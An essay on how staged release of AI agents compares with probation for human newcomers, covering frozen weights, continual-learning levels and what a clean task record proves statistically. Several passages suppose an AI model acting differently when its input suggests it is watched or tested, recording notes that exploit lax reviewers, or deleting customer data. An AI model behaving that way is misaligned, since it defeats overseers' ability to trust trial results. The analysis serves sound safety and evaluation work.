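# Earned trust for frozen AI models and for agents that learn during deployment

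## Probation for people and staged release for AI models

Graded deployment means giving an AI system wider permissions in steps, with each step depending on how the system behaved at the last. It resembles a probationary period at work, and people can easily describe it in similar terms, saying that a system earns trust, builds a track record and gets something like a promotion. Part of the comparison holds, but it is doubtful where learning is concerned. A new employee learns during probation, whereas most AI models now in use have fixed internals that don't change on the job.

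Suppose a software company hires a junior engineer and, in the same week, starts using a coding agent (a language model with tools to edit files, run tests and submit changes). For the first month, a senior engineer reads every change either one submits. Their code passes review and neither strays outside the task, so the company then lets both merge small changes without review.

Over that month the engineer has learned from several dozen review comments. She broke the build once, saw how it affected her colleagues, and now runs the full tests before asking anyone to review her work. She also knows that people have begun to rely on her, which may change how she behaves. The company has learned about the coding agent's model over the same month, but the model's weights are the same as on the first day. If some odd combination of instructions and error messages would have led it to delete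 a table of customer records then, the same combination would be just as likely to do so now.

### How newcomers change as their duties grow

The best-known account of people growing into a role this way is an anthropological work, *Situated Learning* (Lave and Wenger, 1991), which examined midwives, tailors, naval quartermasters, butchers and recovering alcoholics. Lave and Wenger call the newcomer's position legitimate peripheral participation. The newcomer participates by doing some of the real work of the trade. Her participation is peripheral because her share of the work is small and her mistakes do little harm. It is legitimate because the established members accept her and let her see the rest of what they do. From there she moves towards a full role.

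Lave had watched this among Vai and Gola tailors in Monrovia, Liberia, where an apprenticeship averaged five years. Apprentices started on hats and children's drawers and ended with a formal suit, according to passages from the book reproduced in *Stories from "Situated Learning"*. They learned the steps of making each garment in reverse. They first attached buttons and hemmed cuffs, later sewed the pieces together, and learned to cut the cloth last. This order kept serious failures rare. Unlike a crooked hem, which can be unpicked, a bad cut would have cost someone income, since the shops bought the cloth for the next few pairs of trousers out of one day's sales, as Lave reported in *Teaching, as Learning, in Practice* (1996).

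The training of quartermasters, who plot a ship's position, is even closer to graded deployment. A novice takes depth readings and bearings as one of a team of six long before he is allowed to stand a watch. When he does, an experienced sailor stays nearby, monitors him closely and takes over if he cannot keep up with the ship's navigation.

Described like that, apprenticeship is a cautious ordering of tasks, which a company could easily copy for a coding agent by starting it on documentation, then moving it to tests, small fixes, and finally the production database. In *Situating Learning in Communities of Practice*, a chapter from the same period, Lave makes a stronger claim about the person. She treats growing skill as one part of becoming a member of the trade, and says that membership motivates the skill and gives it meaning. She also notes that apprenticeships usually involve no external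 tests and little praise or blame, because the apprentice and everyone around him can see his progress in the work. So the same hours of hemming show what the apprentice can do and turn him into someone who can do more. We can call these effects revealing and shaping.

The evidence for shaping is ethnographic. Lave spent years around particular shops and had no comparison group. Weeding out people unsuited to tailoring cannot explain much here, since by Lave's count at least 85 per cent of those who began the apprenticeship finished it and stayed in the trade. The apprentices' skill plainly changed, but it is harder to establish whether their values did. Lave says they were also learning how to make a living and why a master of the trade deserves respect, but that is her interpretation of what she saw.

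A period of limited duties does not automatically shape the newcomer, either. Lave retells a study of butchers' apprentices in a programme that combined trade school with on-the-job training. Supermarket managers put them on the meat-wrapping machine, where they were most useful, in a different room from the skilled men cutting meat. The apprentices had legitimate jobs and could have built up spotless records, but they had no access to the work they had come to learn. In a passage reprinted in New Learning Online's *Lave and Wenger on Situated Learning*, Lave and Wenger themselves warned that legitimate peripheral participation is a way of understanding learning, not a teaching technique. A manager therefore cannot create it by drawing up a series of permissions.

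### Weights, training and the freeze

An AI model is shaped earlier, during training. A neural network consists of units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit's activity influences another's. The weights start out random, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and learning consists of adjusting them. In pretraining, a language model predicts the next fragment of a text, a procedure compares the prediction with the actual fragment, and every weight shifts slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This process repeats over an enormous collection of text.

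Developers then adjust the weights further, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its common form, people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences. The main model produces new answers, the second model scores them, and training adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. This process resembles a supervisor correcting a junior's work more closely than anything else in a model's history does.

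After that the developers stop training and save a snapshot of the weights. They evaluate it with benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), then release it. The weights don't change after release, even when a user tells the model that it did a good job. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promises customers in *Model IDs and versioning* that it does not update the weights behind an existing model identifier and that a new version gets a new identifier.

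There are decent reasons to freeze a model. If it updated on every user's reactions, Transformer notes, bad actors could easily make it racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it lose some of its original training. Neural networks tend to overwrite earlier learning when they are trained on something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model could lose its tendency to refuse harmful requests as well as facts and skills. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that whatever produces those refusals is stored in the same weights as everything else, with no barrier between them. An update meant to teach a model one company's codebase could therefore also weaken its refusals.

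AI models are usually trained, frozen, evaluated and then deployed, and graded deployment is a way of doing the last step slowly. A tailor's apprentice gets harder tasks while he is still learning, partly to help him learn, whereas a model's permissions start to widen after its training is over.

### How a system can still change after release

That last statement needs qualifying, because the model is only one component of what a company deploys. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployed systems by where adaptation happens. A frozen system, as the paper defines it, carries nothing from one turn of a conversation to the next. Above it are three levels of continual learning, labelled CL1, CL2 and CL3.

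The levels can be described using *w* for the weights, *x* for everything the model receives as input, and P(*y* | *x*, *w*) for the probability that it produces output *y*. At CL1, *x* includes the earlier turns of the same session. At CL2, *x* also includes material that the system wrote to an external store in earlier sessions. At both levels *w* is constant. At CL3, *w* changes in response to what happens after release. A single product can combine all three levels.

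| Route of change | What is different afterwards | How long the difference lasts | Level in Pacchiardi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Does not apply | Frozen |
| Within one session | The conversation so far, which the model reads as input | Until the session ends | CL1 |
| External memory | Stored text or data that the agent reads back later | Until someone edits or deletes it | CL2 |
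| Online update | The weights of the system in service | Until a further update, or until someone restores an old snapshot | CL3 |
| Successor retraining | The weights of the next version | Until a later version replaces it | Frozen for each version, CL3 for the line of versions |

In what follows, a frozen model is one whose weights do not change while it is in use. CL1 and CL2 systems contain frozen models in this sense. Pacchiardi and colleagues reserve the word "frozen" for systems with no adaptation of any kind. Their definition excludes nearly all chat products, because these take account of the user's earlier messages.

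Successor retraining, in which developers train the next version on data from the deployment of the current one, fits the scheme awkwardly. CL3 requires that experience after deployment modify the system's parameters, but here the deployed version never changes, and its experience shapes the weights of the next version instead. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, an essay on a personal blog, describes a hypothetical in which Anthropic adds successful coding sessions to the training of its next model and releases a new model every month. The essay argues that this would not be continual learning. That seems right about each model but not about the series, which does change in response to deployment, in large and infrequent jumps.

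How much a model changes at once probably matters less for trust than the time between the change and its release. A developer that trains a successor model can test the finished snapshot before anyone relies on it, whereas an online update changes a system that is already in use. The time before release can be very short, though. Some developers already retrain on live use every few hours, and at that pace the two methods are hard to tell apart.

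### Bounded, legible and shared

A system's level alone does not determine how worrying it is. In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Subramani and Arike add three distinctions that can apply at any level, which they treat as matters of degree.

An update is bounded if it can move the agent only a limited distance from the snapshot that evaluators tested before release. An unbounded update can move the agent arbitrarily far, so the test results may no longer describe it.

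What an agent has learned is legible if people can read it. When the agent keeps its lessons in a text file, a reviewer can open the file, notice a line that shouldn't be there, and delete it. People can read little or nothing of a change spread over billions of weights with present tools.

An agent's memory can also be private or shared. Coding agents that read the same project file already have a limited shared memory. A month of good conduct by one of them is weaker evidence of how it will behave than it appears, because what it does next week may depend on something another agent wrote today. Human colleagues also influence one another, but they can't edit each other's memories.

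External memory can be unreadable and weight changes can be reversible, though Subramani and Arike regard unbounded, inscrutable updates as much the more serious risk. Cartridges, a research technique from 2025, compresses documents into arrays of numbers that the model uses in place of the text. The underlying model stays fixed, but the stored material is unreadable. Subramani and Arike classify the technique as external memory, while Pacchiardi and colleagues cite what appears to be the same work as an example of weight modification. Low-rank adaptation adds thin layers of trainable weights on top of a frozen base. An operator can remove these layers, but the model's conduct may still have changed a lot while they were on.

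Legible memory, in which all of an agent's acquired habits are stored in text files, makes the agent easy to inspect. The drawback is that the agent is equally easy to copy, because copying the files also copies the habits.

### Two hard cases

From here on, "learning agent" means an AI agent whose behavior depends on its earlier experience in deployment, through stored memory or changed weights. Two ordinary products are difficult cases for this definition.

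Suppose the coding agent from the opening example keeps a notes file. In its second week, a reviewer objects to an edit in the billing code, and the agent writes down that it should ask before touching billing. In the third week, it reads the note and asks. It is now a learning agent, because its behavior depends on what happened on the job, but the model inside it is still frozen. In the notation above, *x* has changed and *w* has not. If the file were deleted, the agent would go back to behaving as it did in the first week. Transformer compares such systems to the man in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and tattoos.

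If a note gets the agent to ask about billing, the company has the behavior it wants, and much current work takes a similar approach. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that the field largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context, that is, of choosing what text the model has in front of it. But an engineer who asks about billing because of a sticky note on her monitor is behaving well, and nobody would yet say that she has become a careful person. The difference matters when the note is missing, or when a situation it doesn't mention calls for the same caution. It also matters when the notes are bad, since an agent could as easily record that a certain reviewer never opens the test logs. The track record the company has built up belongs to the model together with its notes file, and is only weak evidence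 about the same model with a different file.

The other case is a product that keeps its name when the company replaces the model behind it. For some of its earlier models, Anthropic offered aliases, short names that pointed to the most recent snapshot. When a new snapshot came out, the company moved the alias to it, typically within a week, according to its *Models overview* for developers. A customer who used the alias could have had eleven months of good results from one model and one month from another, all logged under the same name.

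Replacing the model with a new snapshot does not by itself mean that the product has learned. If the developer trained the new snapshot on data from the old one's deployment, the product line has learned through successor retraining, though neither model learned anything while in use. If the new snapshot owes nothing to that deployment, no experience has carried over, and the situation is more like an agency sending a different temp with the same badge. A customer usually cannot tell which happened. In both cases, the first eleven months of the record come from a model the product no longer uses.

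Pinning the version removes most of this problem, but a track record always covers the whole system, including the software around the model. Anthropic says the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while a model's weights stay fixed, and that this occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour.

### The claim about frozen models

The thesis examined here is that graded deployment reveals a frozen model's dispositions but does not shape them. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, such as stopping to ask when instructions conflict. A frozen model's weights fix the probability of every output given every input. Widening the model's permissions changes the inputs it will meet, because it now sees other files and tools, and changes what its outputs can bring about, but it does not change the weights. Any tendency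 the model has after the promotion was therefore present before it, including tendencies the model had no occasion to show at earlier stages.

By definition, a frozen model's weights do not change between stages of release, so nothing that depends only on the weights changes either. This matters in practice because the model cannot grow into extra freedom as a person can. A manager may give a junior engineer slightly more freedom than her record supports, expecting her to grow into it, and may well be right. That the stages reveal something about the model is an empirical claim. How much they reveal, and about which conditions, depends on what the model encountered at each stage.

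The claim applies only to the model, and the setup around it can still improve. During the first month, the senior engineer will have rewritten the agent's instructions, added an automatic check or two, and learned which tasks not to give it. If the second month goes better, these changes may be the only reason.

A promotion can also change the model's input. Suppose the company tells the agent in its instructions that nobody reviews its small changes any more. A frozen model may then start taking more care, or less, on the day of the promotion. That tendency was present from the start, but the company could not have seen it in the first month unless somebody had tested the model with that instruction.

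## What being trusted does to a human newcomer

After three months, the junior engineer from the opening example has made no serious mistakes apart from that one broken build, and she runs the full tests before every review. Her manager can explain this good record in three ways, which lead to different forecasts for the following year.

She may have been careful when she arrived, in which case the three months only let the company find out. This is screening, where a trial period reveals a trait that was fixed beforehand. A company that hires ten engineers and keeps the six careful ones ends up with a more careful team, even though none of the ten has changed.

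She may have been careful because someone was checking and carelessness could have cost her the job. In that case, the trial period is an incentive to behave well while it lasts. An engineer who hates writing tests can write them during a three-month trial and stop when it ends.

Or the work may have changed her. She may now run the tests out of habit, know which parts of the code break easily, and care what happens to the people who rely on it. Shaping is any such change in skill, habits or loyalties that remains after the trial ends.

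The manager can't tell from the record alone which of these happened, since a careful person, a worried person and a person who is becoming careful can all submit the same code. It helps to know how the newcomer worked at the start and what she does once the checking stops. If her conduct gets sharply worse in the week probation ends, the incentive probably explains much of her earlier good conduct. Shaping is the better guess if her conduct began badly, improved and then stayed good without supervision. Often more than one effect is present.

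### Working to look able

The standard economic model of the incentive effect doesn't require a threat of dismissal. Bengt Holmström published it in 1982 and again in 1999, as *Managerial Incentive Problems*. The economist Eugene Fama had argued that concern for future wages would keep managers working hard even without bonuses, and Holmström worked out how far that was true.

In the model, a manager's output in each period is the sum of her ability, her effort and luck. Nobody, including the manager, knows her ability, and employers see only her total output. Employers compete to hire her, so her wage in each period equals the output they expect from her.

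Suppose there are two periods. After the first, employers subtract the effort they think she made from her output and treat the rest as a mix of ability and luck. Let *h* be the precision (one divided by the variance) of their prior belief about her ability, and *k* the precision of one period's output as a measure of it. Each extra unit she produces raises their estimate, and with it her next wage, by *k*/(*h* + *k*). If a unit of next period's pay is worth *β* to her now, she adds effort until one more unit would cost her *β* × *k*/(*h* + *k*). In the last period she makes no effort, because there is no later wage to raise.

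Employers can do this calculation too. They know how much effort to expect, so they subtract its effect from her output and get an unbiased estimate of her ability. Her effort doesn't mislead them, but she can't stop making it, because they would read a fall in output as low ability.

So she works because employers are still learning how able she is. If their initial estimate is only as precise as one month's output, the first month gets a weight of one half in their revised estimate, while the twelfth gets one thirteenth. Holmström found that when ability is fixed, effort from this motive falls towards zero over a long career. If ability keeps changing at random, some effort persists because employers always have something new to learn. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some mathematical errors in Holmström's paper and clarifies its assumptions, but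 the results stay qualitatively the same.

Nothing in the model changes the manager herself, because her effort raises this period's output but not her ability. This particular reason for her to work hard has nearly gone by the time employers know most about her, which is awkward for anyone who promotes people on long records.

### Twelve weeks at an Italian bank

To test for an incentive effect in real workers, researchers need a date when the threat of dismissal ends and little else changes. In *The effect of employment protection on worker effort*, Ichino and Riphahn (2005) used a date set by employment law. They followed 545 men and 313 women hired for white-collar jobs at a large Italian bank between January 1993 and February 1995. The bank could dismiss them at will for their first twelve weeks. After that, they had some of the strongest protection against dismissal in the OECD, a group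 of mostly rich countries.

Ichino and Riphahn's *Absenteeism and Employment Protection* measured sick leave as a share of each five-day week. The rate was low throughout but more than doubled, from 0.68 per cent during the twelve weeks of probation to 1.50 per cent over the following forty weeks. For an average recruit, this comes to less than half a day off during probation and about three days in the next forty weeks.

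Screening can't explain the rise, because all 858 people appear in the data for all 52 weeks, so the workers were the same before and after probation. Ichino and Riphahn controlled for seasonal effects in case, for instance, the bank hired mostly in autumn and people then fell ill in winter. They then added age, sex, schooling and marital status, and then features of the branch, including how often its other staff were absent. The estimates barely changed. They also included a time trend to pick up any gradual effect of settling in, and it was not significant.

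The timing also helps to distinguish between incentives. The career concerns Holmström described should fade gradually as the bank learns about a recruit, and colleagues should also influence her gradually, as she learns how much absence they tolerate. Ichino and Riphahn instead found that absence jumped at the end of probation, particularly among men, which points to the threat of dismissal.

In their model, a worker gains something from each extra day off but raises her chance of dismissal. Write *p* for the strength of legal protection, from 0 (none) to 1 (dismissal is impossible), and *C*(*a*) for the chance of dismissal that *a* days off would bring if she had no protection. Her actual chance is (1 − *p*) × *C*(*a*). She takes days off until the gain from another one equals the extra chance of dismissal multiplied by how much more the job is worth to her than unemployment. At *p* = 1,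 days off no longer raise her chance of dismissal, so nothing in the model limits her absence.

The bank's protected recruits still called in sick on only 1.5 per cent of working days, so something other than fear of dismissal must have kept most of them coming to work. It may have been career hopes, habit, regard for colleagues or good health, and sick leave figures don't distinguish between these. The study is therefore good evidence that probation can improve conduct through incentive alone, but it provides no evidence that incentive explains most good conduct.

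It is also unclear whether the conduct during probation was better. Ichino and Riphahn warned that people who work while mildly ill may recover more slowly and infect their colleagues. A recruit who comes to work with flu improves her attendance record but perhaps leaves the branch worse off. They also noted that keeping absence low is probably easier for three months than for years, so a permanent probation might not have the same effect.

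### Trusting people to make them trustworthy

So far, trusting someone has meant little more than no longer checking or threatening her. Some philosophers think that trust can also improve the person who receives it. Horsburgh's *The ethics of trust* (1960) calls this therapeutic trust, where one person trusts another partly to make him more trustworthy. The philosopher Richard Holton later gave a standard example, in which a shopkeeper learns that her new assistant has a conviction for petty theft and has to decide whether to leave him in charge of the till. She may do so in the hope that he will live up to her trust.

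Philip Pettit's "The Cunning of Trust" (1995) offers one explanation of how this could work. Most people want others to think well of them. When the shopkeeper hands over the till, she shows the assistant, and anyone who is watching, that she considers him reliable. He will lose that good opinion if money goes missing, so he has a reason to be honest even if he feels no loyalty to her. Pettit calls the tendency to respond this way trust-responsiveness. The "cunning" in his title refers to getting reliable conduct from a motive that isn't especially admirable.

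The mechanism Pettit describes is mainly an incentive, with esteem taking the place of the wages in Holmström's model. It works only if the assistant thinks someone would notice a theft. He might also get used to being honest, but Pettit's argument doesn't depend on that.

Victoria McGeer's answer, in "Trust, Hope and Empowerment" (2008), comes closer to shaping. On her account, the person who trusts shows the other a hopeful picture of what he could do, and he comes to see himself that way and tries to live up to it. If he makes the standard his own, he can keep applying it after he leaves the shop. This is the strong version of the claim that trusting someone can make him trustworthy.

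The main objection is that the shopkeeper may not be trusting the assistant at all. Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, accepts that trusting someone can strengthen a relationship or build that person's self-esteem. But she holds that to trust someone fully is to believe that he will come through, and nobody can believe something merely because believing it would be useful. The shopkeeper can decide to hand over the till for the assistant's own good, but to the extent that this is her reason, she isn't trusting him.

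In Pettit's version, the assistant responds to the shopkeeper's good opinion of him. If he finds out that she gave him the till to make him more trustworthy, he learns that she had doubts, and he has less of a good opinion to protect. McGeer has a better reply to this problem, since hope doesn't require the shopkeeper to pretend. She can tell him honestly that she doesn't know whether he'll manage it but thinks he can. Whether he does then depends on him, and he may still take the money.

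Experiments offer some support for trust-responsiveness, though on a much smaller scale. In "The Hidden Costs of Control" (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld paired strangers in a laboratory and asked one person in each pair to choose how much money to give the other. The recipient could set a minimum beforehand or leave the choice free. Most people gave less when the recipient set a minimum, and many of those who gave less said they had taken it as a sign of distrust. When Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012, they mostly found much smaller effects. Even if people do respond to trust, an encounter of a few minutes can't show that it changes them permanently.

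### Learning the job and earning the keys

There is more evidence on newcomers at work in general. *Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization* (Bauer, Bodner and colleagues, 2007) pooled 70 samples of new employees to test a two-step model. In the model, the way an employer brings people in and how actively newcomers seek information should help them understand the role, master its tasks and win acceptance from colleagues. This adjustment should in turn lead to better performance, more commitment to the organisation and a lower chance of leaving. The results generally supported the model.

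Employers bring newcomers in differently, and the differences bear on probation. In a structured start, the employer puts newcomers in groups, trains them away from the job, takes them through a fixed sequence on a fixed timetable, gives them experienced colleagues as models and affirms who they already are. At the other extreme, the employer leaves them to work things out for themselves. *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization* (Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier meta-analyses found a structured start is associated with better adjustment. The paper's own update identified 256 studies and analysed 183. It underlined the importance of acceptance by colleagues and of proactive personality, a trait newcomers bring with them.

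That last finding is a reminder that these data still include the effects of screening. People who would have settled in anyway may ask more questions and get more help. Many of those who don't settle in also leave. Bauer and colleagues cite one estimate that, even before the pandemic, over a third of new hires left within their first year. A survey of those still there at month twelve will find a well-adjusted group even if no individual has become better adjusted. In 2007, Bauer and colleagues checked whether results differed between studies that followed people over time and studies that took a single snapshot. That was sensible, but following people over time doesn't establish that a correlation is an effect of training.

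The outcomes are also only indirect evidence of trustworthiness. A newcomer who learns what her job requires and comes to feel committed to her employer has really changed, and she seems likely to be more dependable as a result. But this doesn't show that she has become more honest, or more careful when no one is looking.

Medical training comes closer to graded deployment, because trainees take on dangerous work in explicit steps. Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher on medical education, proposed in 2005 that hospitals divide the work into "entrustable professional activities", units of practice such as admitting a patient from the emergency department. Supervisors decide how much freedom to give a trainee for each activity. On the usual scale, she first watches, then acts with a supervisor in the room, then with a supervisor on call, then alone, and finally supervises others.

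Supervisors make this decision separately for each activity, so a resident may admit patients alone while someone still stands next to her for a lumbar puncture. The supervisor has to judge how she'll handle a patient neither of them has met, and her success rate so far is only partial evidence of that. For this reason, ten Cate and his colleagues ask supervisors to consider whether the trainee is honest and conscientious, knows her limits and asks for help. A resident who has never called for help might be excellent or might be hiding trouble.

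All three effects probably occur in such a programme. Supervisors learn which residents are careful, residents have good reason to impress them, and each step brings practice that the previous one didn't allow. It's hard to say how much each effect contributes, because supervisors give the most freedom to the residents who are already doing best. Comparing promoted and unpromoted residents therefore doesn't separate the effect of responsibility from the reasons for granting it. Entrustment scales help supervisors make these decisions, but a hospital's use of them doesn't show that responsibility makes doctors more trustworthy.

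### When the work teaches the wrong thing

Shaping can also give a newcomer habits nobody wanted her to have. Lave and Wenger describe a mild case, in which butchers' apprentices were stuck at the wrapping machine. At work they learned to wrap meat quickly, while their trade school spent time on techniques that supermarkets no longer used.

The butchers' case also complicates the findings on structured starts. Training newcomers away from the job is part of the structured pattern associated with good adjustment, yet for the butchers separation was the problem. The effect of separation may depend on whether newcomers also get to see the work. A new bank clerk who spends two weeks in a classroom and then sits next to an experienced colleague does, but an apprentice in the next room does not. This is hard to tell from the studies because they often combine several features of a structured start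 into one score.

Medical students are a more worrying case, because they do get access to the real work and may be less kind afterward. "The Devil Is in the Third Year" (2009), by Mohammadreza Hojat and colleagues, reported on 456 students who entered Jefferson Medical College in Philadelphia in 2002 and 2004. The students rated their own empathy with patients on a questionnaire at entry and at the end of each year. Among the 121 who completed it all five times, scores held steady for two years, fell in the third and stayed down until graduation. At Jefferson, as at most American schools then, students moved from lectures to the wards in the third year. There they met overworked doctors, some of whom presumably showed them that there was no time for sympathy.

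Jerry Colliver and colleagues disagreed in a 2010 paper, "Reports of the Decline of Empathy During Medical Education Are Greatly Exaggerated". They reexamined eleven studies and found that the declines were mostly very small on the questionnaires' own scales. Hojat's questionnaire has twenty items, each scored from one to seven, so a four-point drop in a student's total averages a fifth of a point per item. Colliver and colleagues also objected to low response rates, and doubted that students' self-ratings are a good guide to what patients experience. A year later Melanie Neumann and colleagues reviewed eighteen studies of students and residents and concluded that most did show a decline.

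The two sides partly answer different questions. A small average fall in scores can recur across many studies and still be too small for a patient to notice. A student who has met frightened patients may also judge herself more strictly than she did as a beginner, and so rate herself lower while behaving just as well. More studies that rely on self-ratings won't fix this problem. The evidence for some decline in scores seems reasonably good, but the evidence that clinical training makes students treat patients worse is much weaker.

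Even so, this possibility matters to anyone who relies on probation. Supervisors on a ward could promote a student because their records show that her notes are accurate and her procedures safe, in the same year that she learns to stop listening to patients. The records would not show that change unless someone measured how well she listens.

### The same three effects in a frozen model

Screening carries over easily to AI models. A company can watch what a frozen model tends to do, then keep it or replace it. If the company tries five models and keeps the most careful one, its service improves even though none of the five has changed, as with the ten engineers.

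The effect of incentives carries over partly to frozen models. A frozen model has no wages to protect and, unless it keeps notes, no memory of last month's work. But training can leave it with a tendency to act differently when its input suggests that someone is watching, and some models do recognise tests. Such a model could behave well during a trial and change suddenly afterwards, as happened at the Italian bank, because somebody had deleted one sentence about review from its instructions. This tendency wouldn't fade with a longer record, as effort does in Holmström's model, because the weights hold no trace of the record.

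Something similar is true of trust-responsiveness. If operators include an instruction telling the model that they rely on its judgement, this may well change what it does, for better or worse, in every session where the instruction appears. The effect ends when they remove the instruction, whereas a person who had responded as McGeer hopes would have kept the standard.

A frozen model's weights are fixed, so experience can't lastingly improve or harm it. A month of bad examples won't make it behave worse once they are out of its input.

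| Effect of the trial period | In a human newcomer | In a frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | The employer finds out how careful she already was | Possible: the operator finds out which dispositions the weights already produce |
| Incentive | She behaves well while dismissal, wages or esteem are at stake | Something like it is possible: the model acts differently when its input suggests that someone is watching |
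| Shaping | Her skills, habits or loyalties change and stay changed | Impossible in the model, though stored notes can change the agent around it |

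## What a good record shows about a model that cannot change

A trial period can't improve a frozen model, so its value depends on how much the company finds out from it. Suppose the coding agent has now finished 3,000 tasks, reviewers have found no serious failure in any of them, and the company wants to give the agent more freedom because of that record. The inference needs four premises:

1. The model's weights are the same as they were during the trial.
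2. The instructions, tools and stored memory around the model are the same.
3. The tasks it will get resemble the tasks it has had.
4. Its conduct doesn't depend on being watched, or on little being at stake.

If all four are true, the company can expect the agent to go on failing about as rarely as it has so far.

As before, *x* is everything the model receives and *w* is its weights. For each *x*, there is some chance that *w* produces a serious failure. The agent's failure rate is the average of that chance over the inputs it gets, so the rate can't change unless *w* or the mix of inputs does. This argument doesn't fully apply to a junior engineer, because she changes while she is earning her record.

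Strictly speaking, the premise about being watched is redundant. A frozen model can react to an observer only if something in its input reveals the observer, and in that case the inputs have changed. The premise is still worth listing separately, because two tasks can look identical to a manager and differ only in whether the input reveals an observer.

### What 3,000 clean tasks leave open

Even if all four premises hold, the record supports less than people tend to assume. Surgeons have the same problem when they report a series of operations without a death. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that if something has not happened in *n* cases, the 95 per cent upper limit on its probability is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30.

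To see where the 3 comes from, suppose the agent fails on a fraction *p* of its tasks, and one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance of *n* tasks without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. For 3,000 tasks, the limit is 0.1 per cent. If the true failure rate were higher, the agent would complete all 3,000 without a failure less than one time in twenty.

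Suppose the company then gives the agent 100,000 tasks a day. The clean record doesn't rule out a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, which would mean 100 serious failures every day. That rate is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. But an agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks would produce the same clean record about three times in four, so the company would struggle to tell it from an agent that fails once in a million.

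Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 300,000 tasks without a failure. The agent would finish those in three days at full scale, but the company would then be taking the risk before it had assessed it.

A manager may care more about the next stretch of work than about a failure rate. A Bayesian calculation of how that work will go starts from a prior, a set of beliefs about the failure rate before any data come in. Suppose she uses a uniform prior, treating every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After *n* clean tasks, her belief in each rate *p* is proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaging the chance of *m* more clean tasks over those beliefs gives (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 3,000 clean tasks, the next task has a 99.97 per cent chance of going well. The chance that the next 3,000 all go well is only about even, and for the next 100,000, a single day's work, it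 is about 3 per cent.

These figures depend on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone who claims to know nothing, gives more weight to failure rates near zero and makes the chance of another 3,000 clean tasks about 71 per cent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting results when no failures have occurred, and recommends basing the prior on what one knows. That is sensible, but a company that uses outside knowledge of the model is no longer relying on the record alone.

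Software engineers reached similar results long before language models. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that if a program has run for some time without failing, an observer with no other information should give it an even chance of running for the same time again. A common requirement for critical systems in airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To give a program even odds of running for another billion hours without failing, the observer would first have to watch it do so for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

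The requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because 1,000 aircraft that meet it still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years of flying. Strong prior beliefs can't easily make up for the missing evidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers who test for 1,000 hours and want to claim a median of a million hours before failure must more or less believe that figure before they start testing.

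Airliner certification is a useful example for graded deployment. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), tests before certification might cover about 1,000 flights, while the aircraft of one type may eventually make 100 million or more. Engineers can still justify putting the aircraft into service because regulators initially need confidence only about perhaps the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Those months then provide evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar approach for self-driving vehicles, called confidence bootstrapping, in which each stage of deployment depends on a cautious estimate of failure-free operation over a limited period ahead.

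This seems the best statistical case for widening an agent's use in steps. But the aviation argument starts with a substantial probability that the software has no relevant fault, based on how engineers built and checked it. It's hard to see what would justify the same belief about a language model, which nobody wrote line by line and which usually chooses its words partly at random. Without that belief, the uniform prior gives the agent only even odds of getting through each doubling of its total experience without a failure.

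### Keeping the set-up the same

A customer can usually keep the same weights by pinning a version, but has to trust the provider not to change them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that outsiders have little information about how often providers update their models. Even if nothing changes, a model that samples its words at random can handle the same request well one day and badly the next. The record therefore measures how often the model succeeds, and a single success on a particular task is weak evidence that the model does that task reliably.

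The set-up around a frozen model is harder to keep constant than the model itself. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that when people speak of a program's reliability, they mean its reliability in a particular environment, and that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another. Engineers had no method for predicting a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

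A bridge that has carried 40 tonnes will normally carry 30, because load is a known source of stress and the bridge responds to it smoothly. But software fails on particular combinations of events, so engineers can't assume that an input slightly different from one that worked is nearly as safe. This applies at least as much to a language model, whose input may include a page of instructions, several files and an error message. A sentence added to the instructions to stop one kind of mistake could cause another kind elsewhere.

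Suppose the company edited the agent's instructions once a month during a six-month trial, and the agent did 500 tasks under each version. On a strict reading, only the 500 tasks under the current version count, so the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.6 per cent rather than the 0.1 per cent that all 3,000 tasks would give. That is probably too strict, since most edits are harmless. The earlier tasks must be some evidence about the current version, but nobody has a good measure of how much.

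### Why wider permissions start a new record

A promotion usually gives the coding agent a different kind of work, whereas an airliner's later stages are more flights of the same kind. The agent's future tasks then no longer resemble its past ones. It can't delete a table of customer records until it has access to the production database, so its 3,000 clean tasks include no trials of that decision. With *n* at zero, the 3/*n* rule sets no limit, and the uniform prior gives even odds on the first attempt. The company may have good reason to expect much better, but that reason has to come from outside this record, perhaps from the developer's tests or from other customers.

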